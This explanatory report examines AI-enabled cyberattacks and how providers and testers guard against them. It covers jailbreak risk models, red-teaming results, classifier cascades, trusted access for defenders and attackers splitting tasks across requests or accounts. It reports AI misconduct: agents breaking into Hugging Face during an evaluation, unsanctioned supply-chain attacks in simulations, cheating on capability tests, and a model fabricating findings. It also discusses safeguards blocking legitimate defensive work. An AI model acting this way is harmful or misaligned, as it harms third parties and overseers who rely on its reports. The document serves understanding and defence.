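| No AI model | 1% | 0.2 | – |
| Unprotected model | 5% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Protected model | 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The risk that the model adds is the last column multiplied by the expected damage of one success. The full calculation also averages over attackers who spend different amounts of time. If the developer's limit is 0.3 additional successes a year, this model passes only with its safeguards.

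A universal jailbreak, which works on every request, can undo the result. If it takes six hours to find, the total delay is six hours whether the attacker needs four answers or 40. That is a small part of an eight-week attempt, so the added risk would rise almost to the level of the unprotected model. Most novices couldn't find such a jailbreak as quickly as AISI's testers, but they could use one that somebody else had published.

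For this reason, the developer in the example keeps testing after release and watches for jailbreaks on social media and the black market. It must fix a problem or restrict access within a month. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, three months passed between a universal jailbreak appearing and the risk crossing the limit, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harm that an attacker could cause in a few days or with a handful of answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case unsolved.

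The red team measures the evasion time, but estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chances of success depend largely on specialists' judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. In the example above, if specialists expected 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the added risk would double to 0.4 and the model would fail. A developer should therefore show how the result changes with each estimate, and should not release a model that passes only with the most favourable estimates.

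### When developers grade themselves

Developers have good reasons to test their own filters, since they know the design and can test a model long before outsiders see it. But a bad result can delay a product, and the developer usually chooses the attacks, the grader and which figures to publish. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test set is OpenAI's own, outsiders can't tell how well it represents real attackers.

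Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, said that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework", according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The newspaper reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. AISI shares its findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

Outside testers may still depend on the developer for access. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. In return, METR got access that ordinary customers don't have, including a version without the usual restrictions and the model's full reasoning. METR disclosed these terms, but readers can't know whether OpenAI's review changed the published account.

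Testers who work for AI developers don't always produce flattering results. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke filters including Google's own Model Armor. Whether testers gain from finding a weakness matters more. Clymer and colleagues would pay red-teamers well for getting past the safeguards and exclude anyone with shares in the company. They would also keep the developer from training the filter on the red team's attacks, except through the routine repairs that real attacks would also trigger. Otherwise the filter could learn to stop those testers without getting better at stopping anyone else.

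## How is AI used in cyberattacks?

Attackers use AI mainly to do familiar work faster and against more targets at once. AI companies have documented break-ins in which a model did most of the hands-on work, though people still chose the targets. In tests, the strongest models can take over a simulated company network by themselves. A model that succeeds in tests won't necessarily succeed against real networks, and forecasts based on test results have already been wrong by a wide margin.

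### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

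The operators built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, so that each request looked legitimate by itself. They also posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted the stolen data. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to breaking in.

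Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. But the percentage depends on the measure used. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore only 3 or 4%, although it included the decision to attack.

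Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many outside experts doubted the attack's degree of autonomy more than the attack itself. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls the operation a hybrid and finds the 90% figure hard to believe. She thinks existing tools and scripts could have been about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks trivial but is alarmed that an AI system largely coordinated them.

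Other critics complained that they couldn't check the account. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, traces of the attacker such as file fingerprints. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic for publishing none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The report could be accurate even if Anthropic had an interest in regulation, but without the indicators, readers have to take Anthropic's word for how the work was divided between the AI and the human attackers.

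Some independent evidence indicates that attackers use language models. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity, which published technical traces, concluded with high confidence that a group believed to have links to China was using such models. According to The Stack, Volexity's reasons included the group's nonsensical decisions and the speed and variety of its campaigns. An OpenAI report from the same month describes more modest help, such as basic prototypes of software for controlling infected computers.

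### Extortion, espionage and stolen AI accounts

Criminals were using Claude Code in a similar way before the espionage campaign came to light. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes an attacker who stole data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. The attacker used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to take and write the ransom notes. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to set the demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another criminal, who apparently couldn't write working malware without Claude, sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200.

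A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

| Attacker | Scale | Work done largely by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | rebuilding malware when security products detected it |
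| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | many companies, including about 200 customers of one software provider | collecting customers' data and login tokens |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | about 50 organisations | searching security products for unknown flaws |
| French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered | writing attack code and building a search engine for stolen personal data |
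| Russian-speaking criminal | about 30 AI companies in four days | looking for weaknesses in many systems in parallel |

The attackers worked quickly. In one ShinyHunters case, they used one stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also says a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so an operation's autonomy is a poor measure of its harm.

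According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Two involved previously unknown flaws, but such flaws can be exploited with familiar techniques. The French-speaking hacker exploited one in the publishing software WordPress on at least four websites, and the Chinese-speaking group confirmed in its own laboratory several flaws in a security product.

All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The finding is encouraging, but it covers only misuse that Anthropic can detect.

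Attackers also steal access to AI models. The French-speaking hacker used only other people's API keys for a month. These keys are the credentials that let a program use a model. The owner pays for the requests, which look like the owner's own traffic, so checks on new accounts don't stop them. The criminal who attacked AI companies got keys through prompt injection, planting instructions that made one company's automated testing system disclose its credentials. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

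### Which stages of an attack changed?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines more ordinary misuse across 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
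| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in the same network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it to make decisions inside a network they had already entered. This began to change in the second six months of the study. Developing tools became 12% less frequent and phishing 8.6% less frequent, while searching a compromised system for accounts became 8.9% more frequent.

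Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample is also selective, since it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail.

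In the cases above, AI sped up work at nearly every stage, including scouting targets, writing tools, finding flaws, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. Attackers did all of this before, often with automated tools. The newer element is software that uses the result of one stage to start the next without waiting for a person. For example, the Russian-speaking group's agents tested its malware against security products and altered it until the products no longer detected it. Attackers have to rework a tool once defenders learn to detect it, and this kind of automation makes that much less work. Using a victim's own AI account to run an attack is also new.

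### Capability tests

Misuse cases show what attackers have done with the models available to them, while capability tests can include stronger models under controlled conditions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the simplest practical test of hacking skill, a model has to exploit a security weakness to find hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

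Real attacks combine many such skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

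In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, gives better evidence of progress because the earlier version never finished it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

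A high score can also overstate a model's skill, because the model may have reached the goal through an unintended shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to look at how a model reached the goal.

### Trends and forecasts

AISI measures the trend by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task in a set of narrower exercises would take a human expert, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

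h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months (D = 8 months), which means it grows 2.8-fold each year. By February 2026, its estimate of D was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI says it's unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

The estimates were uncertain even before those two models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, but this limit leads it to underestimate the new ones. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time despite the limit, so AISI can no longer use them to measure how much further the model's horizon extends.

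AISI says its curve is not a prediction. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, those doublings would have taken a little over three years at the November rate and about two years at the February rate. Mythos Preview was completing the eight-hour tasks within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. Six tasks don't fully measure its horizon, but they do show that both extrapolations were far too slow.

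Damage is even harder to forecast, because it also depends on who gets the models and how well defenders respond. Anthropic expects more attackers, from individuals to organised groups, to adopt automated attack software. Access will probably widen, since AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a sceptical argument that the release of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage, but it is weaker evidence that the models are harmless, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers may need time to learn to use a new model.

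### Simulated networks and real ones

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than most real networks. The model starts with access to a network that contains weaknesses for it to find. AISI adds that the range lacks active defenders and security features that real networks often have, and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, staff might respond to an alarm by disconnecting a computer or changing a password. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

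As an invented example, suppose defenders have a 3% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chance that they miss all 32 is 0.97³², or about 38%. A model that finishes the undefended range 60% of the time would then finish the defended one 23% of the time. Each company would be much safer, but an attacker willing to target any company could try 50 similar networks and expect to take over about 11.

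Ranges can also underestimate the danger. A real attacker can help when the model gets stuck, as the operators in several of Anthropic's cases could, and can pay for more computation. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and expects models would do better with more tokens.

AISI has since made its tests harder, but Help Net Security reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off still took over AISI's hardened network. This undermines the objection that models succeed only against undefended networks, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against real companies.

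### From test results to thresholds

AI developers set thresholds in advance to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds two main kinds of threshold in its members' policies. One covers models that can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other covers models that can carry out a whole attack by themselves.

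To choose a test for a threshold, a developer starts with a serious outcome, such as an attack on a power grid, and works out the steps that lead to it. The developer then identifies the steps where most attackers fail for lack of skill or time, and tests whether the model helps attackers get past them. For instance, if few criminals can find unknown flaws in a certain kind of software, the developer measures how often the model finds one. The Frontier Model Forum says that no single test is likely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

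OpenAI has two upper levels. A model reaches a level if it meets either of the conditions in that row.

| Level | Whole attacks | Unknown or exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| High | automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets | automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
| Critical | devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal | finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks, without human help |

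A success on "The Last Ones" would not by itself put a model at High, because the network isn't reasonably hardened, but it would be a good reason to run a harder test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies don't agree on what counts as a well-protected system or as "significant" help. Companies also set different thresholds, so a model could exceed one company's and stay below another's. Most policies focus on low-skilled attackers and barely cover experienced state groups, which also gained from AI in Anthropic's espionage cases.

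OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution and without definitive proof that the model met the definition. This approach is sensible when a model completes nearly every task in a test, because the result then shows only the minimum it can do. About seven months later, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Thresholds for misuse assume that someone wants to carry out an attack, but in this case there was no malicious user to screen out. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims through software or suppliers the victims trust.

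## How do providers block requests for cyberattacks?

Providers train their models to refuse clearly malicious requests, check each exchange with classifiers, and restrict accounts that keep asking for risky work. OpenAI's own tests suggest that these measures block most requests for attack code from ordinary accounts. They also block security professionals who need the same code for legitimate work, and they probably work less well against an attacker who spreads a task over many accounts.

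### Permission isn't in the text

Compare two requests to a hosted model:

- I own this online shop. Check its login page for flaws.
- I don't own this online shop. Check its login page for flaws.

Both requests are for the same work, but only the first sender has the right to order it. A dishonest sender would use the first wording, and the model can't check who owns the shop. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have caused friction for people working in good faith because of this ambiguity.

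A provider may also see only part of a task. Finding out which software a company runs, reading about a known flaw in it and setting up a test copy are ordinary tasks for an administrator, but together they can be preparation for a break-in. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI therefore assesses the risk of whole operations as well as single answers.

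### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. (An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a flaw.)

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software, moving stolen data out | block everything |
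| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it, teaching | allow, apart from false alarms |

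Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but blocks these techniques because they can do so much harm. On its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic let professionals apply for looser blocks on high-risk dual use, but not on prohibited use.

The line between high-risk and low-risk work depends partly on what other companies release. Finding a flaw is high-risk work if only Fable 5 can do it. Once several widely available models can find the flaw, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it too.

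OpenAI similarly bars even its vetted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised tests. With GPT-6 Astra, it also restricts two kinds of dual-use work for everyone outside its trusted access programme: large-scale automated searches for flaws, and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together.

### Refusals, classifiers and account checks

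The first layer is the model's training. OpenAI trains its models on simulated agent tasks, some based on real cybersecurity sessions, because an agent's actions can do harm even if its final answer looks harmless.

The second layer is a cascade of classifiers. For Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that reasons about the content compares it with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's activations and can pause an answer while it is being written. A separate check then determines whether the answer may continue.

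The third layer is account review. If an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, first with software and sometimes with staff. It can then add monitoring, block more requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove advanced cyber features, or suspend or ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may also temporarily limit API access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity.

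OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk. In this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use work it normally allows. The classifiers also monitor more context for these users. Two customers who send the same question may get different answers because of what they asked before.

Account checks are harder when the account belongs to a company with thousands of customers. Such a company can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company's other customers. Without the identifier, OpenAI can't easily tell whether requests come from one persistent attacker or a hundred curious customers.

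OpenAI's list of account measures ends with a ban and does not mention referral to the authorities. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the US government evidence about distillation campaigns, so they could do the same with evidence of cyberattacks.

These layers look for malicious users. Astra also has a monitor for harmful actions that no user requested. It checks the model's reasoning and actions during a task and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the task. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models in July would have prevented its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that month.

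### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Claude Fable 5

OpenAI first used this approach at scale in February 2026 for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned in *Cyber Safety* that automated checks could mistake developers' ordinary work for an attack. It expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected but gave no number.

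At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool showed users a notice when they were switched away from GPT-5.3-Codex. Other users could get a weaker answer without knowing why, until OpenAI added the notice elsewhere. Affected users could regain access to the model by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI recognised that joining wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move away from account-level checks. But at the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still described measures against whole accounts after repeated flags.

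In March, OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Anthropic followed in April with Claude Opus 4.7, which it used to test automatic blocks before a broader release of models as strong as Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*.

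Anthropic also tried to weaken Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. According to jcmunera, a practitioner's blog, the model scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, while Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. The two models also differ in general ability, so the gap doesn't measure the training's effect. A model that can reproduce almost three quarters of the flaws still needs other safeguards. The blog warned security staff that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests that Opus 4.6 had accepted, but the warning doesn't show how often this happened.

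When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic sent flagged cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told users when it did so. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that the system might also route some legitimate security work away from Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

Like the biology filter, the cyber classifiers include a safety margin. Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic published detailed examples of what it wants to block, but not how often the classifiers block harmful or legitimate cyber requests, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the margin adds or how much legitimate work it stops. The best outside evidence is FAR.AI's search, which found no universal jailbreak for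 Fable 5 but used only published techniques.

Anthropic also invites researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and has drafted a scale for their severity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it:

- gives attackers abilities they can't get from existing tools
- works on many kinds of task
- takes little effort to turn into an attack
- is easy to find.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Before anyone knew of the flaw, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. Today, the same jailbreak would score 0 if it did nothing else, because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is more informative than a count of jailbreaks, which treats trivial and dangerous ones equally, but scoring a jailbreak requires knowing what attackers can already do with other tools.

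### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra found

OpenAI published more figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and some of them show how much defensive work the safeguards stop. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed with a standard account and with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted defenders. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attacker could use a flaw, which helps defenders decide what to repair first.

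| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra can complete at least 92% of the exploit tasks, so a lack of skill explains few of the failures on a standard account, and the safeguards explain nearly all the rest. OpenAI wants to withhold this help from people it hasn't vetted, so these failures aren't filter errors in the usual sense. But an honest defender with a standard account still fails to get a proof of concept more than nine times out of ten. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

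Daybreak Blue leaves many limits in place. On a separate set of sensitive requests, which includes chaining exploits and bypassing logins, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with a standard account and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and open to fewer customers, completed 95%. Most of that difference probably comes from fewer refusals, though some may come from its extra training.

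Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts without help from the classifiers. Half of the attempts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. Even if Astra refused every attempt in the other half, it must have refused at least 83% of the attempts from this unfamiliar attacker, so its resistance extends beyond the attacker it trained against.

A high refusal rate can also mean that a model blocks legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5% of the same jailbreak attempts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

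OpenAI then attacked Astra with all its safeguards in place. It retried earlier cyber jailbreaks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. None produced an exploit that counted as a success. OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. It says it added protections against them. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 GPU hours.

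Four private red-teaming organisations, unnamed in OpenAI's account, also looked for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary customers, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. The result is encouraging, especially after AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6. But OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome, and a jailbreak that helped with only one important task might not have met those criteria.

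### GPT-6.2 and the stricter limits of November

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is better at attacking software than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested both on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter version, reached 50.5%.

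In early tests, both new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the problem only partly mitigated. According to the card, OpenAI plans to reduce cyber refusals at launch only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group that it approves separately.

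OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter limits hinder some legitimate vulnerability research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks. So defenders without special access get less help from the new models than from GPT-6 Astra, even though the new models are more capable.

The outside security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. However, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. AISI, also an outside tester, placed the model among the strongest for cyber work. These results are about the model's skill and don't show how well its safeguards work.

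PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. Two weeks before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and test flaws, to approved customers (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). PYMNTS considers the models now on general sale comparably able. This overstates what an ordinary buyer gets, because the safeguards block much of the dangerous work. But the weaker resistance to jailbreaks makes it risky for a bank to rely on those safeguards.

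### Complaints from defenders

Some security researchers say even Daybreak Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed (TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). Defenders can run the same open-weight models, so the limits don't leave them with worse tools than the attackers. But a defender whose requests are refused loses the several-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight models on cyber tasks.

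Delays matter most during an attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that the people responding to the break-in at Hugging Face couldn't use frontier models during the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He thinks Daybreak Blue, which covers incident response and malware analysis, solves this problem. It can do so only for people who already have access when an attack begins.

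Classifiers can also interrupt defensive work that the written policy allows. Anthropic's examples for Fable 5 classify taking malware apart as benign, but the company later warned that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models. Malware analysis and malware development involve much of the same code, so a classifier with a wide safety margin is likely to flag analysis as development.

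Both companies accept that they block some legitimate work. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and points affected defenders to trusted access. Anthropic tells professionals to apply for its Cyber Verification Program and says it may adjust the classifiers in response to feedback. Retraining did help with Fable 5's biology filter, but biology may be easier because most biology questions don't resemble work on weapons, while a defender's request for a proof-of-concept exploit can be identical to an attacker's.

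### When an attacker splits the work

Splitting an attack into separate requests can defeat checks on single exchanges, as it did for a time in the 2025 espionage campaign. But Anthropic detected the campaign, so the operators' activity as a whole revealed more than the separate requests did.

Weak signs add up. As an invented example, suppose one customer in about 10,000 is an attacker and the rest are ordinary programmers. Suppose also that an attacker is three times as likely as a programmer to send each of a series of requests, and that the requests are independent. After n such requests from one account, the odds that it belongs to an attacker are

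3ⁿ / 10,000

After one request, the probability is about 0.03%, far too low to justify action. After five it is 2.4%, and after ten it is 86%. If the attacker splits the ten requests evenly between two accounts, the probability for each account is only 2.4%, and with ten accounts it is 0.03%. To combine the evidence, the provider has to link the accounts, which involves the same methods and difficulties as detecting scrapers.

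Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so they are hard to link even within one account. Astra's monitor for unrequested actions can't join these requests into a complete history, and any other check that depends on the whole conversation would have the same problem.

An attacker can hide even more of a task by splitting it among several companies' models, since each company sees only its own part. The companies can share indicators of misuse, but nobody monitors an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. An attacker could plan the attack with such a model and send only the difficult steps to a stronger hosted one.

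Checks on single exchanges still help when a difficult step is suspicious on its own. An attacker who needs a new exploit for a well-protected system has to ask for something close to it at some point, even if the other requests look harmless. Splitting a task also takes skill, because the attacker has to divide it and combine the results, although software can do part of this. These checks are therefore likely to hinder a novice more than an experienced group. None of the test results above measures how often providers catch a task that an attacker has spread over several accounts.

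Monitoring a whole account may also fail to distinguish an attacker from a penetration tester, who works through much the same steps in much the same order. In the example, ten requests separate an attacker from ordinary programmers, but a hired tester might send the same ten. To help the tester and stop the attacker, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified employer or the client's written permission.

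## Who should get the less restricted models?

Trusted access means giving vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. A provider often can't tell an honest request for attack code from a dishonest one, but it can check who is asking. The main benefit is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models. That head start has recently lasted about four to seven months, which is long enough for some defenders but not others.

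### How a defender gets in

A penetration tester may need proof-of-concept exploits, which GPT-6 Astra almost never produces for a standard account. She can apply to OpenAI's trusted access programme, now called Daybreak. OpenAI weighs her identity, the risk, what she plans to do and how far she could strengthen security for others. The last criterion probably favours someone who maintains widely used software over someone who protects one small firm.

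CyberScoop reported that OpenAI required identity verification and bank-style "know your customer" checks for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted users. Such checks link a tester's requests to her real identity, so she could lose clients if she misused the model, but they can't establish that she is honest.

If OpenAI approves her, she may use the model only for authorised defensive work, and OpenAI's usage policies and other safeguards still apply. An administrator must enable access for her profile or for a particular project. In OpenAI's programming app, she then turns on reduced refusals with a switch. With at least one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, API requests that leave out the access setting get the standard safeguards. This helps prevent her company's other software, such as a public chatbot that outsiders could manipulate, from running with the looser rules.

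OpenAI can withdraw a penetration tester's access to a less restricted model if she attacks a company that hasn't hired her, but it first has to tell that attack apart from her paid work.

### OpenAI's applicants and Anthropic's partners

OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. It also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work and took expressions of interest in a separate, invitation-only programme with more permissive models. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. According to McCann's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous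 Threats Grow* (2026), by August the programme had two tiers, Blue and Red, and only Red included the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

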